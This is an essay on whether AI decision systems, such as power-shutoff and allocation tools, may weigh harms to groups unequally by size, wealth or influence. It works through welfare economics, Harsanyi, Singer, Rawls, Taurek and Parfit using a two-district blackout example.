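# Should Political or Economic Weight Influence How AI Systems Trade Off Harms Across Groups?

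## What it means for an AI system to weigh harms between groups

An AI system weighs harms between groups whenever it chooses, or helps an official choose, between options that hurt different people. Long before software made such choices, economists and philosophers studied them in welfare economics, the study of when a society is better or worse off, and social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. A narrower dispute within these fields is whether a group's size, money, contribution to the economy or skill at lobbying can justify giving harm to its members more or less weight.

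Several kinds of system already weigh harms between groups. Electric utilities use risk models to help decide whether to cut power to some customers to keep a damaged line from starting a fire near others. Kidney-allocation rules determine which patients get an organ and which keep waiting. Courts in the United States use software that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) estimated how a high score from one such tool, Compas, changed the number of days a defendant spent in jail. Chatbots also involve this kind of tradeoff, because a company trains one model for many people who disagree about how it should answer.

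### The weighted sum

Take each group that an option would hurt. Multiply the number of people in it by the harm to each person, and multiply the result by a harm weight. Add up the groups and pick the option with the smallest total. In symbols, option *a* gets the score

$$H(a) = \sum_g w_g \times n_g \times h_g(a)$$

where *n* is the number of people in group *g*, *h* is the harm that option *a* does to each of them, and *w* is the group's harm weight: the number by which the system multiplies a unit of harm to a member of that group before it compares the options.

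Economists usually express this weighing in terms of benefits. A social welfare function is a formula that turns everyone's gains and losses into one score for ranking options. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) uses the standard version, in which a planner multiplies each person's utility by a weight, adds up the results and looks for the highest total. Minimising weighted harm is the same calculation, with harm counted as negative utility.

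*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) bases the formula on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If society's preferences between risky prospects obey the usual axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are, then its preferences must take the form of a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not specify the weights, which are difficult to choose.

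Few systems contain this formula in their code, but many act as if they did. Hu and Chen studied classifiers, programs that sort cases (such as loans to grant or refuse) with as few costly errors as possible. They proved that for any set of decisions a classifier makes, there is a set of weights that would lead a welfare-maximising planner to make the same decisions, so the weights can be inferred from the decisions. The inferred weights depend on assumptions about how much each person gains from a favourable decision, so they describe the system's behaviour and need not match anything its designers intended.

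### Two districts and a power cut

Suppose demand for electricity exceeds supply, and a city's AI system must cut power to one of two districts. Engineers call this load shedding, and according to *Fairly Wired* (2025) they usually do it without considering fairness. Option X cuts off district P and does 6 units of harm to each of its 1,000 residents. Option Y cuts off district Q and does 1 unit of harm to each of its 5,000 residents.

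| Rule | X (cut off P) | Y (cut off Q) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal harm weights | 6,000 units | 5,000 units | Y |
| Majority vote, residents voting in their own interest | 5,000 votes | 1,000 votes | X |
| P's harm priced at half because P is poorer | 3,000 units | 5,000 units | X |
| Q's harm multiplied by 1.5 because Q is organised | 6,000 units | 7,500 units | X |

With equal weights, the system cuts off Q. Each of the other three rules gives some advantage to numbers, money or organisation, and each moves the blackout to P. The blackout moves to P whenever Q's weight is more than 20 percent higher than P's.

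The example is simplified. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that utilities now use AI for jobs such as forecasting demand and deciding which equipment to maintain first, a more limited role than choosing whose power to cut. The arithmetic also assumes that 6 units of harm to one person are exactly as bad as 1 unit to each of six people. Card and Smith (2020) point out in *On Consequentialism and Fairness* that a plain sum cannot distinguish between two outcomes with the same total and very different distributions. That objection does not change the choice here, since someone who cared only about the worst-off resident would also choose Y.

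Two further terms describe what the equal-weights rule may get right. Equal consideration is the principle that equal harms count equally, whoever suffers them. Anonymity is the formal condition that swapping two people's positions leaves the ranking of options unchanged. The rule that gives P's harm half weight fails this condition. If every resident of P trades places with someone in Q, 1,000 people from Q now face 6 units each under X. X's score rises from 3,000 to 6,000 and Y's falls from 5,000 to 4,500, so the rule now picks Y, although the pattern of harm has not changed.

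A defender of the rule could reply that people should keep their incomes when they swap positions, in which case the rule satisfies anonymity. So whether a rule satisfies anonymity depends on what a "position" includes. Hu and Chen impose a symmetry condition that moves the weights along with the people, so a formula with very unequal weights can satisfy it.

### Four places where power can enter

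A tool now used in California helps show where a group's power can enter a calculation of harms. Southern California Edison's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report for July 26, 2026 De-Energization Event* (2026) describes how the company compares the harm of cutting power to a circuit with the harm of a wildfire the circuit might start if left on. The tool gives each harm a score that combines safety (50 percent), hours without power (25 percent) and money (25 percent), then divides the wildfire score by the blackout score. A ratio above one favours the blackout. Machine-learning models supply some of the weather forecasts, and a human incident commander makes the decision. In the July event, the company warned 5,631 customers and cut off 65.

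Power can first influence the weighing of harms through the head count. Even with equal weights, a bigger group brings a bigger total, and Q's 5,000 units come entirely from its numbers. The total also depends on who is counted. Card and Smith write their welfare function as a sum over the "entities under consideration", and a group with little influence may find some of its members left out. If the city's records miss 167 of P's 1,000 residents, perhaps because they live in unregistered flats, X scores 4,998 and the blackout goes to P. The unit of counting matters too. Southern California Edison counts customers when it measures lost hours and lost money, so a household of six weighs the same as someone who lives alone.

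Economic weight can enter less obviously, through the unit used to measure harm. Utilities often measure the harm of an outage by the value of lost load, an estimate of what customers would pay to avoid losing power. *Equity in Energy Resilience* (Murphy and Kwoka, 2024) calculates such an estimate for the San Francisco Bay Area, valuing lost time at a person's wage. By this measure, an eight-hour outage costs a typical earner in the bottom tenth $60 and a typical earner in the top tenth $2,138, nearly 36 times as much. Adding a week's spoiled groceries and dividing the total by each household's weekly budget reverses the order for the same outage, with the poorer household losing 53 percent of its budget and the richer one 23 percent.

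Southern California Edison avoids the problem, at least between customers, by assuming a flat loss of $250 for each of them. For fire damage, it values every threatened building at an average replacement cost, so expensive houses count the same as cheap ones. Other models allow more variation. *Restoring Power Fairly* (Mao, Mehrani and colleagues, 2026) studies the order in which crews should repair a grid after a disaster. Its efficiency benchmark minimises the cost of the power supplied plus the cost of unmet demand. It calculates the second cost by multiplying each location's unmet demand by its value of lost load, the price put on each unit of electricity not supplied. This gives higher priority to places that use more electricity or have a higher value of lost load.

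Measuring harm in units other than money can also favour some groups over others. *Managing Wildfire Risk and Promoting Equity through Optimal Configuration of Networked Microgrids* (2023) compares three ways to score the harm of a power shutoff: by the amount of electricity lost, by the vulnerability of the people cut off, and by the two multiplied together. Scoring by electricity alone favours heavy users. These may be richer households with bigger homes, but richer households may also own more efficient appliances, so whether the bias favours richer or poorer households needs checking in each case.

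The formula multiplies measured harm by a harm weight, so halving P's harm by changing the unit it is measured in gives the same result as halving P's weight. The two look different to an inspector, though, because a city could set every harm weight to 1, publish the list, and still count P's residents at half by measuring their losses in dollars.

The harm weight is the most direct route and the hardest to interpret. Southern California Edison scales up its estimate of deaths and injuries on circuits that serve many customers with disabilities and other access needs, or many critical facilities. One of Mao and colleagues' alternatives to the efficiency benchmark multiplies each location's shortfall by an index of social vulnerability, then minimises the largest product. Both may be consistent with equal weight, because someone who depends on a breathing machine suffers more from the same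 blackout, and a multiplier that reflects this only corrects the estimate of harm per person. One test is whether the multiplier would still be needed if the city could measure each person's harm perfectly. If not, it was standing in for missing information, and equal consideration allows it. Q's multiplier of 1.5 is not a correction of this kind, since being well organised does not make a blackout any worse.

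The company's weights of 50, 25 and 25 percent apply to kinds of harm rather than to groups. They can still affect which group the result favors when one group faces mostly death and injury and the other mostly lost hours and income.

Someone chose all these numbers, and Kasy and Abebe's central question about algorithms is who gets to pick the objective and who owns the data. They propose to treat the weights implied by a system's decisions as one measure of the social power of the people those decisions affect. In their court example, the algorithm's objective concerns reoffending, while the defendant cares about days in jail. The objective includes jail days only if someone with authority over it adds them. Card and Smith conclude that arguing for any one way of valuing outcomes is "fundamentally a political act". That seems right, and it also applies to arguing for equal weights.

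Influence at this level is also the easiest to miss, because it works through the other numbers and may leave no separate record. Southern California Edison files its method with a state regulator, where critics can read it. That may be unusual, since an expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. In a city with such a utility, the residents of P would struggle to find out that anyone had given them less weight.

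### Weight in the sum and weight in the decision

It is easy to confuse how much each person's harm counts with how much say each person has in the decision. Wojtowicz and colleagues separate the two by using *w* for a person's weight in the welfare sum and λ (lambda) for a person's weight in the procedure that picks the outcome. Their leading example of such a procedure is a lottery in which one person is drawn at random and chooses the outcome, where λ is each person's chance of being drawn.

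If all 6,000 residents have an equal chance in this lottery, five times out of six it draws someone from Q, who chooses X. The expected harm is about 5,833 units, less than the 6,000 under a majority vote but more than the 5,000 under equal harm weights. P still probably loses its power, even though everyone has an equal say. Anonymity doesn't protect P either, because a majority vote satisfies it. Swapping any two residents leaves the tally at 5,000 to 1,000.

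Both procedures take into account which option people prefer, but not how much they stand to lose. If the harm in P rose from 6 units each to 600, the vote would come out the same. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, for this reason, the lottery can fall short of the best achievable welfare by an arbitrarily large factor. The worst cases arise when a few people strongly prefer one option and an overwhelming majority weakly prefers the other. They also report that this pattern was generally absent from the data they examined, on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. How often real conflicts resemble P and Q is an empirical question.

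Ignoring the size of people's losses also has an advantage, because a system that asks residents how badly a blackout would hurt them and adds up the answers gives them a reason to exaggerate. If everyone in Q reports 1.3 units instead of 1, Y's score becomes 6,500 and the blackout moves to P. Under the lottery nobody gains by lying, and Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the same holds when a suitable vote settles each question separately. Equal weight in the sum requires a reliable measure of harm, but the people who know most about the harm have a stake in the answer.

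Conversely, a group can have equal weight in the sum but none in the decision. P's residents would be in this position if an engineer set every harm weight to 1 without consulting anyone. Developers often leave weight in the decision to chance when they train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a model learns from people's judgements of which of two answers is better, the developer may never choose anyone's λ. Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that the make-up of the pool of raters still determines it.

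## The argument for equal weight, and the departures it allows

The case for giving everyone the same harm weight is much older than the formulas. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who popularized utilitarianism, wanted laws judged by the total well-being they produce. His follower John Stuart Mill reported his dictum as "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". Mill meant that one person's happiness counts exactly as much as another's if the two are equal in degree, with some allowance for differences in kind.

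Mill also thought that people have a right to equal treatment except when some recognised "social expediency" requires the reverse. This exception is narrower than it sounds, because social expediency depends on the general interest, which Mill treats as a total in which each person counts once. A city may treat districts P and Q differently if doing so serves the total, but it may not give Q's residents more weight when calculating that total.

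Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, wrote that one individual's good is "of no more importance" than another's from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". He made an exception for cases where helping one person is likely to do more good than helping the other. He also held that anyone who treats two people differently must be able to name a difference in their natures or circumstances that is a reasonable ground for it. Sidgwick admitted that this principle mostly shifts the burden of proof. It excludes little by itself, since being rich or well organised is also a difference in circumstances, and someone still has to say which differences are reasonable grounds.

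### Singer's argument

*All Animals Are Equal* (Singer, 1989) starts from the fact that people differ in intelligence, in kindness and in how much pleasure and pain they can feel. If the demand for equality depended on people being equal in such respects, its supporters would have to give it up.

Singer argues that equality is a prescription for how to treat people, and that a difference in ability is no compelling reason to give anyone's interests less consideration. He gives two reasons not to base equality on the claim that races and sexes have equal abilities on average. First, the claim does not answer someone who wants to put the interests of people with IQs above 100 ahead of everyone else's, because that hierarchy does not divide people by race or sex. Second, it makes the case against racism depend on an unsettled scientific question, so racism would become partly defensible if some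 difference in ability between races turned out to be genetic.

Singer instead asks whether a being has the interest, which requires a capacity to suffer or to enjoy things. A mouse has an interest in not being tormented because it can suffer, whereas a stone has no interest in not being kicked along a road. If a being can suffer, its suffering counts as much as similar suffering in any other being, as far as rough comparisons are possible. Singer is criticizing the treatment of animals, and he complains that few of the philosophers who accept the principle for humans extend it to them.

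Like IQ, money and organisation don't justify giving someone's interests more weight, because they don't make a blackout hurt more. The argument does allow different treatment. Singer points out that a pig has no use for a right to vote. In the city, equal consideration might mean providing a generator for a resident on a breathing machine and sending a text message to the neighbour.

But someone can agree that IQ is a bad reason for unequal weights without agreeing that the weights should be equal. Singer defends equal weights mostly by noting that leading moral philosophers of different schools presuppose some such principle. Mill also gave no independent argument for it. When Herbert Spencer objected that utilitarianism takes an equal right to happiness for granted, Mill replied that the equal value of equal amounts of happiness was the principle of utility itself and needed no prior premise.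 Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, observe that Mill and Sidgwick also took for granted that well-being should be added up. They credit Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for adding.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The weighted sum that Wojtowicz and colleagues use comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His aggregation theorem is about lotteries, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it with three premises:

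1. For each person, the ranking of lotteries from better to worse for that person obeys expected utility theory. In other words, it is consistent enough that one can give each outcome a number (its utility) and rank lotteries by their average utility.
2. The ranking of lotteries from better to worse overall obeys expected utility theory too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle, because it applies before anyone knows how the lottery will turn out.

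It follows that the overall ranking must match a weighted sum of individual utilities,

$$U = \sum_i w_i \times u_i, \quad w_i > 0$$

where *u* is a person's utility and *w* is that person's weight.

A two-person example adapted from West (2020), in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, shows why the premises lead to adding utilities. In the outcome (2, 0), the first person gets 2 units of utility and the second gets none. If a coin toss decides between (2, 0) and (0, 2), each person has an even chance of getting 2, which is worth the same to them as 1 for certain. Both people are therefore indifferent between the coin toss and (1, 1), so by the third premise these options are equally good overall. By the second premise, the value of the coin toss is the average of the values of (2, 0) and (0, 2). The value of (1, 1) must therefore be exactly halfway between those two values, which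 rules out any formula that gives a bonus for an even distribution.

West goes further and concludes that (1, 1) is exactly as good as (2, 0). This requires the extra assumption that it makes no difference who gets the 2. West says in a footnote that Harsanyi's premises do not clearly imply this assumption, but they do not imply it at all. Suppose the first person's utility counts triple. Then (2, 0) scores 6, (0, 2) scores 2 and (1, 1) scores 4, which is still halfway between them. All three premises hold, and they would still hold if the first person's utility counted a million times as much as the second's.

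So the theorem does not rule out the unequal rules in the two-district example. A city can satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises while counting P's harm at half, or Q's at 1.5 times, its normal weight.

This is easy to miss because people often write Harsanyi's conclusion as a plain sum with no weights. They can do so because a person's utility numbers have no fixed unit. Suppose a resident is indifferent between a guaranteed four-hour outage and an even chance of an eight-hour outage or none. For this resident, the eight-hour outage is twice as bad as the four-hour one, which we could represent with harms of 1 and 2 or of 100 and 200. We can therefore get a plain sum by choosing a larger unit for one person and a smaller one for another, but the weights are then built into the units. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, accepts this criticism and agrees that the theorem establishes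 weighted utilitarianism at most.

### What makes the weights equal

Equal weights are meaningful only if a unit of welfare is the same amount for someone in P as for someone in Q. People's choices between lotteries cannot supply that common unit. One proposal, relative utilitarianism, assigns 0 to each person's worst outcome and 1 to their best. If X and Y are the only possible outcomes in the city, each resident scores 1 for the option they prefer and 0 for the other, however much they stand to lose. Adding the scores only counts how many residents prefer each option, so P goes dark, as it did under the majority vote.

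The common unit therefore has to come from a judgement about how bad things are for different people. The economist Amartya Sen was willing to make such judgements by introspection. Card and Smith doubt that anyone can yet measure well-being well enough to compare people fairly. Their doubt is reasonable, but it applies just as much to unequal weights. The results of an allocation rule also imply a comparison of people's harms, even when the rule doesn't state one.

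Once there is a common unit, the weights must be equal if we accept anonymity, the axiom that swapping two people leaves the ranking unchanged. It implies that (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally good, so neither person can count for more. Greaves cites theorems by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that derive unweighted utilitarianism by adding an axiom of this kind. But anyone who thinks Q's residents should count for more will reject the axiom. Harsanyi's premises justify adding up welfare, but the case for equal weights still depends on the kind of reasons that Sidgwick and Singer gave.

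Harsanyi thought he could derive equal weights without another ethical axiom by imagining someone who must choose for a whole society with an equal chance of being any of its members. This is a version of the veil of ignorance. A rational chooser in this position would maximise the society's average utility. In the city, option X gives the chooser a one in six chance of losing 6 units, an expected loss of 1. Option Y gives a five in six chance of losing 1 unit, an expected loss of about 0.83. The chooser therefore picks Y, which is also the choice under equal weights.

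Here the weights are equal because the chances are equal. If the chooser were one and a half times as likely to become any given resident of Q as any given resident of P, the chooser would switch to X. The chances must be equal because the veil is supposed to stop people from tailoring the rules to their own position. Odds that rose with a district's influence would restore the advantage the veil was meant to remove.

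John Rawls made the veil famous in *A Theory of Justice* in 1971, but he used it to argue against utilitarianism. His choosers compare the worst position under each arrangement and pick the arrangement where that position is least bad, a rule known as maximin. They do not weigh positions by the chance of occupying them. Harsanyi's chooser and Rawls's both pick Y in the original example. If P had only 800 residents, X would do 4,800 units of harm against Y's 5,000, and Harsanyi's chooser would switch to X. Rawls's chooser would still pick Y, even if P had a single resident.

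Rawls meant maximin to apply to a society's main institutions taken together, and an example suggests why. Suppose a city faces two power cuts. In the first, it can either do 4 units of harm to each resident of district P and none to district Q, or do 3 units to each resident of both. In the second, the choice is the same with the districts reversed. Maximin picks 3 units for both districts each time, so everyone ends up with 6. If the city had chosen the uneven option both times, everyone would have ended up with 4. Designers who apply maximin to one algorithm at a time can therefore leave the worst-off people worse off.

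In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) argues that AI systems fall under Rawls's principles when they help to run institutions such as courts, welfare offices and credit markets, because they shape people's life chances. Rawls also required that the grounds for such institutions stand up to public scrutiny. Gabriel infers that a company's or a person's private goals are not enough to justify using AI in these settings. Giving harms to a district more weight because it lobbied for this would have trouble meeting that standard, unless the district could give a reason that its neighbours could also accept.

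### Extra weight for the worse off

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. In the formula, they replace each person's well-being with a function that flattens out at higher levels, such as the square root, and then add up the results. With the square root, a fall in one person's well-being from 9 to 4 lowers the total by 1, because that person's contribution drops from 3 to 2. A fall from 100 to 81 also lowers the total by 1 (from 10 to 9). So 5 units lost by the worse-off person count as much as 19 lost by the better-off person, which gives the worse-off person nearly four times the harm weight. This extra weight is separate from distributional weights on money, which reflect the fact that a dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one.

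Suppose P's residents start at a well-being of 100 and Q's at 25. Cutting off P now lowers the prioritarian total by about 305, and cutting off Q lowers it by about 505, so the system cuts off P. Lobbying by Q produced the same blackout in the earlier table, but the two weights would respond to different changes. The prioritarian weight would remain if Q dismissed its lobbyists and stayed badly off. It would disappear if Q's residents became as well off as P's, and the system would then go back to cutting off Q.

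The rule thus gives extra weight because of the person's situation. It also satisfies anonymity, because it depends only on levels of well-being and would treat anyone at level 25 in the same way. But it departs from equal consideration as Singer states it, since the same loss counts for more when a worse-off person suffers it. Better measurement would not remove this weight, though it would remove a multiplier that stands in for missing information.

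Prioritarianism conflicts with Harsanyi's premises. In the earlier coin toss between (2, 0) and (0, 2), with the numbers taken as levels of well-being, both people are indifferent between the toss and (1, 1). But a prioritarian who scores final outcomes by adding the square roots of well-being prefers (1, 1), which scores 2, because either result of the toss scores about 1.41. A defender of Harsanyi can ask who benefits from this preference, since neither person shares it. The prioritarian can answer that the toss is certain to leave one of them with nothing, and that this person will find little comfort in having been indifferent beforehand. Greaves notes that people who think equality valuable in itself have a principled reason to reject the third premise.

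The economist Peter Diamond disputed the second premise in 1967. Under Harsanyi's formula with equal weights, giving the 2 units to the first person and tossing a coin to decide who gets them are equally good. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a fair chance.

Sen raised a deeper objection, that the utilities in the theorem come from rankings of lotteries and may not measure well-being. If they equaled the square root of well-being, Harsanyi's sum would be prioritarian, giving extra weight to gains for the worse off. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory gave it one, so the dispute is largely about words. Either way, the theorem alone cannot show that giving the worse off extra weight is a mistake.

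The theory doesn't require the square root in particular, which is a practical difficulty because every group has an interest in which curve is used. A steeper curve would give the worse off more weight, and a flatter one would give them less. That is a good reason to choose the curve before anyone knows which districts it will help, but it doesn't seem to be a reason to insist on a straight line.

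### Special duties

Doctors owe their own patients more than they owe other people's, and governments owe their citizens things they do not owe foreigners. If so, some decision-makers should give more weight to harm to some people than to others. Card and Smith use the example of a relative who asks for a loan. Common sense favours the relative, but on an impartial view it matters whether a stranger needs the money more.

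Sidgwick tried to fit such duties into the impartial view. He thought each person should, in practice, look after a limited number of others, mostly those closest to them, because this would do more good overall. A doctor who knows a patient's history can do more for that patient than for a stranger. On this account, the special duty is a division of labour, and how well that division works determines the duty's limits. Many people think instead that the relationship matters in itself, and that parents who favoured their children only for efficiency would have missed something.

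On both accounts, the reason for departing from equal weight is a relationship that anyone could have. A good doctor owes a poor patient the same attention as a rich one, and every government owes its citizens the same kind of loyalty. Giving extra weight to organised groups is different because it favours the people who can apply the most pressure.

Power can still affect outcomes indirectly. Some people have no doctor, and some have a government too poor or too corrupt to help them. If every decision-maker looks after its own people, those with the strongest protectors do best, even though nobody favors them because of that strength. Whether an AI system may take sides therefore depends on its job. An assistant that helps one doctor treat one patient can take the patient's side, but a kidney-allocation rule covers the patients of many doctors, so one doctor's loyalty is no reason for it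 to favor that doctor's patient.

Special duties are also easier to defend as reasons to help than as excuses for doing harm. A city may spend its flood budget on its own streets, but it is much harder to justify saving those streets by diverting the flood into the next town. An AI system that gave the town's residents a weight of zero would do the same.

### Desert and responsibility

Mill thought that society should treat equally well all those who have "deserved equally well of it". He argued that people who do good come to expect good in return, and that disappointing them harms them. Rules that treat people as they deserve also serve the general interest by rewarding useful conduct and discouraging harmful conduct. The larger question of whether a patient or a district can earn priority by being useful to others belongs with the discussion of economic contribution.

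Responsibility for one's own losses is a narrower ground for departing from equal weight. Suppose a city offers every household a free battery, and one household repeatedly turns it down. When the electricity fails, the city might give that household's loss less weight because of its refusals, not because of its political or economic power. A critic could still object that the children in the household didn't make that choice.

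Responsibility is a reason to treat individuals differently, but a harm weight for a whole district is the wrong way to act on it. If most households in P refused the battery, a lower weight for P would also penalise those that accepted it and those that were never offered it.

Predictions raise a different problem, because they concern what someone might do rather than what they have done. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, recounts the dispute over Compas, a risk-scoring tool used by courts. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals about twice as often as white defendants. None of the people wrongly marked had done anything to deserve the label. A system can also help cause the conduct it predicts. Gabriel cites the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who notes that a borrower labelled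 a bad risk pays more for a loan and so becomes more likely to default. If a later system gave the borrower's losses less weight because of the default, it would penalise the borrower for something the first system helped cause.

### Objections to impartiality

In *The point of view of the universe*, Williams (2009) argues that Sidgwick's standpoint is too demanding for a human being because it requires people to separate the theory that justifies their actions from the dispositions that make them who they are. Williams thinks this gap leads to an esoteric morality, in which not everyone is meant to know the true justification.

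The charge is strong against impartiality as a way to live, but weaker against impartiality in public office, where people already accept something like it. A judge whose brother is on trial must hand the case to someone else, and nobody takes this to mean that the judge should stop loving him. Software that cuts power to districts has no personal ties to set aside. The worry about esoteric morality carries over, because an electric utility might calculate that total harm would be lowest if the public never learned the real weights. That secrecy would violate Rawls's demand for public scrutiny, so anyone who wants equal weights in public systems probably needs his condition as well as Sidgwick's principle.

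Card and Smith summarise other critics, who object that impartiality is subtly paternalist, puts individual autonomy above relationships and care, and ignores existing relations of power. There is some historical support for these objections. Card and Smith mention otherwise enlightened philosophers who presumed to know what was best for others and thought that certain classes of people did not count. A defender can fairly answer that those philosophers broke the principle of impartiality, and that the principle lets us say so. But this does not explain how a city would notice that it was making the same mistake, since those philosophers also thought they were being impartial.

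Kong objects that equality involves more than distribution. People can receive equal shares of benefits and burdens and still live in a hierarchy that ranks some groups as inferior to others. One of Kong's examples is a study that attributed women's lower earnings on Uber to experience, speed and location rather than discrimination. Kong agrees with critics of the study, who reply that harassment pushes women off the platform before they gain experience and that fears for their safety keep them away from some profitable routes. An AI system could weigh harms to women and men equally in every decision and still leave the harassment, the fear and the pay gap in place.

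A utilitarian might add the harm of being treated as inferior to the measured harms and keep the weights equal. Kong would probably say that this misses the point, because the wrong in a hierarchy lies in how people relate to one another, which a larger entry in the sum does not capture. But this objection does not support weights based on power and, if anything, counts further against them. If the city raised Q's weight by 10 percent because Q is organised, Q's total would rise to 5,500, still below P's 6,000, and the blackout would stay where it was. P's residents would be no worse off by the formula's measure, but their city would have adopted a rule under which they count for less.

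## Group size: adding up harms and counting votes

Weighting everyone's harm equally still gives the larger district an advantage. In the power-cut example, a blackout does 1 unit of harm to each of Q's 5,000 residents, or 5,000 units in total. When a blackout did 6 units of harm to each of P's 1,000 residents, P's total was 6,000, so the system cut off Q. Now suppose a shorter outage lowers the harm in P to 4 units each. P's total falls to 4,000 while Q's stays at 5,000, so the system cuts off P instead. Each resident of P loses four times as much as a resident of Q would have lost, and P loses power because fewer people live there. Philosophers have argued for about fifty years over whether having fewer residents is a good reason to cut off P.

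### Taurek's case against adding

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines owning a supply of a life-saving drug. Six people will die without it. One needs the whole supply, and the other five need only a fifth each. Taurek disagrees with most people, who think he should save the five because five deaths are worse than one.

Suppose the one is David, whom Taurek knows and likes. Many people would allow Taurek to save David. But liking David wouldn't override a real duty to save the five. If the five had a contract for the drug, or if they were soldiers and Taurek was their army doctor, liking David better would be no excuse. Taurek concludes that if liking David is enough to make saving him permissible, there was no duty to save the five.

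He then supposes that the drug belongs to David. Few people would expect David to hand it over and die. If someone told him that five deaths would be worse than his own, he could ask, "Worse for whom?" They would be worse for each of the five, but not for David. Taurek can't make sense of the further claim that the five deaths would be worse, period, in a way that David ought to accept. He thinks that if David may save himself, anyone else without special obligations may also choose to save David.

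Taurek also objects to adding up different people's harms. If a fire threatened six objects of equal value, he would save five rather than one, because the five together are worth more to him. But people matter to him because of what each of them stands to lose, and nobody in a group of five loses five lives. Similarly, nobody in a crowd of people with minor headaches has a migraine. If he had to choose between saving one stranger and saving five others, he would flip a coin to give each of them an even chance, and he would do the same with fifty people on one side.

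When the harms differ in size, he compares one person's loss with one other person's. In the city, he would weigh 4 units for a resident of P against 1 unit for a resident of Q and ignore the figure of 5,000. This doesn't quite commit him to sparing P, because he thinks a rescuer may save one stranger's arm rather than another's life. He accepts, though, that if the gap were wide enough he would help the person with more to lose.

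### Parfit's reply

Parfit (1978) argues in *Innumerate Ethics* that David may keep his own drug because the life at stake is his own, so a bystander does not share this permission. Most people think they may spare themselves a minor pain rather than relieve a stranger's agony. If bystanders had the same permission, they could spare one stranger a minor pain and leave another in agony, which is hard to accept. Similarly, the permission to save a friend depends on the heavy loss the rescuer would otherwise suffer, and a rescuer with no friends among the six does not face that loss. A utility's software has no life or friend of its own to lose, so on Parfit's account neither permission applies to it.

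Parfit also finds nothing puzzling about a sum of suffering. Fifty headaches spread over one person's life could be worse than a single migraine, even though that person never feels all fifty at once. If so, suffering can add up without being felt all together, and Parfit sees no reason why it should stop adding up when the headaches belong to fifty people. Taurek could answer that one person can look back and compare the headaches with the migraine, while nobody can do this for fifty people. That real difference makes the sum harder to estimate, but not meaningless.

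Another argument for counting numbers is based on choosing a policy before anyone knows who will need what. If each of the six is equally likely to be the one who needs the whole supply, a policy of saving the five gives everyone a five-in-six chance of surviving, while flipping a coin gives each a one-in-two chance. All six have reason to choose the first policy, so by Harsanyi's third premise it is better overall.

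This works well for rare emergencies, in which anyone might end up in the smaller group, but less well for P and Q, because people know where they live. Suppose the city has sixty shortages a year and each blackout does 1 unit of harm to every affected resident. A system that adds up harms one shortage at a time will cut off P all sixty times.

In deciding who is worst off, Parfit counts past suffering as well as future suffering, so people who were in agony yesterday have a stronger claim to relief today. A power company could partly remedy the problem in the same way, by keeping a record of who has already had blackouts. Measuring harm properly may also help. A household's tenth blackout probably hurts more than its first, because its savings have run down. Once another blackout would harm each resident of P by more than 5 units, simply adding up the harms protects P too.

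### Whether equality settles the matter

Taurek and Parfit each argue that their own view treats people equally. Taurek ends by comparing a policy of saving the larger number to a policy of saving the rich first. Parfit replies that saving the larger number gives everyone the same weight ("Each counts for one. That is why more count for more"), whereas giving priority to the rich does not.

In *Each Counts for One*, Muñoz (2024) thinks that neither Parfit nor Taurek can win the argument this way. He compares Parfit's view to majority rule and Taurek's to a unanimity rule, under which one option beats another only if everybody prefers it. Both rules satisfy anonymity, since unanimity gives every voter the same veto. But only majority rule satisfies an axiom called responsiveness, which says that if two options are tied and one voter moves towards one of them, that option wins. Under unanimity,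 if one person needs a rescue boat to go north and 51 need it to go south, the options are tied, and they stay tied even if one of the 51 turns out to be in the north.

So both views count each person equally, but they disagree about whether adding a person to one side must break a tie. The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have argued that equal respect requires this. With one person on each side, the two claims balance. If a second person joins one side and the claims still balance, the rescuer seems to have ignored the newcomer. Muñoz replies that an extra vote doesn't always break a tie under a two-thirds majority rule either, and few people would say that the rule treats voters unequally. He suspects that no argument neutral between the two theories can decide whether numbers count.

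He seems to be right about the logic, so the city can add up harms and still give everyone equal consideration, but equal consideration doesn't require it to add. P's residents can't complain that the sum treats them as lesser people, provided the city counts each of them once and at the same weight as everyone else. They can still ask why the city adds up harms at all. The best answer is probably that a policy of adding gives people better prospects when they don't know which group they will be in. As the sixty shortages show, that answer is weakest for a group that is always the smaller one.

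### Adding only comparable harms

Scanlon's theory judges a moral principle by the objections individuals could make to it on their own behalf. Many people's small objections cannot be added up into one large one. Applied strictly, the theory requires cutting off Q, because a resident of P would object more strongly to losing 4 units than anyone in Q would to losing 1. But strict versions also rule out adding up harms in some cases where most people want to allow it.

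*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) starts from two common judgements. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than one person from death. Many would also save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. The first judgement requires adding up harms across people, but adding up all harms would conflict with the second. Voorhoeve's principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, fits both by adding up only harms that are serious enough compared with what the other side stands to lose.

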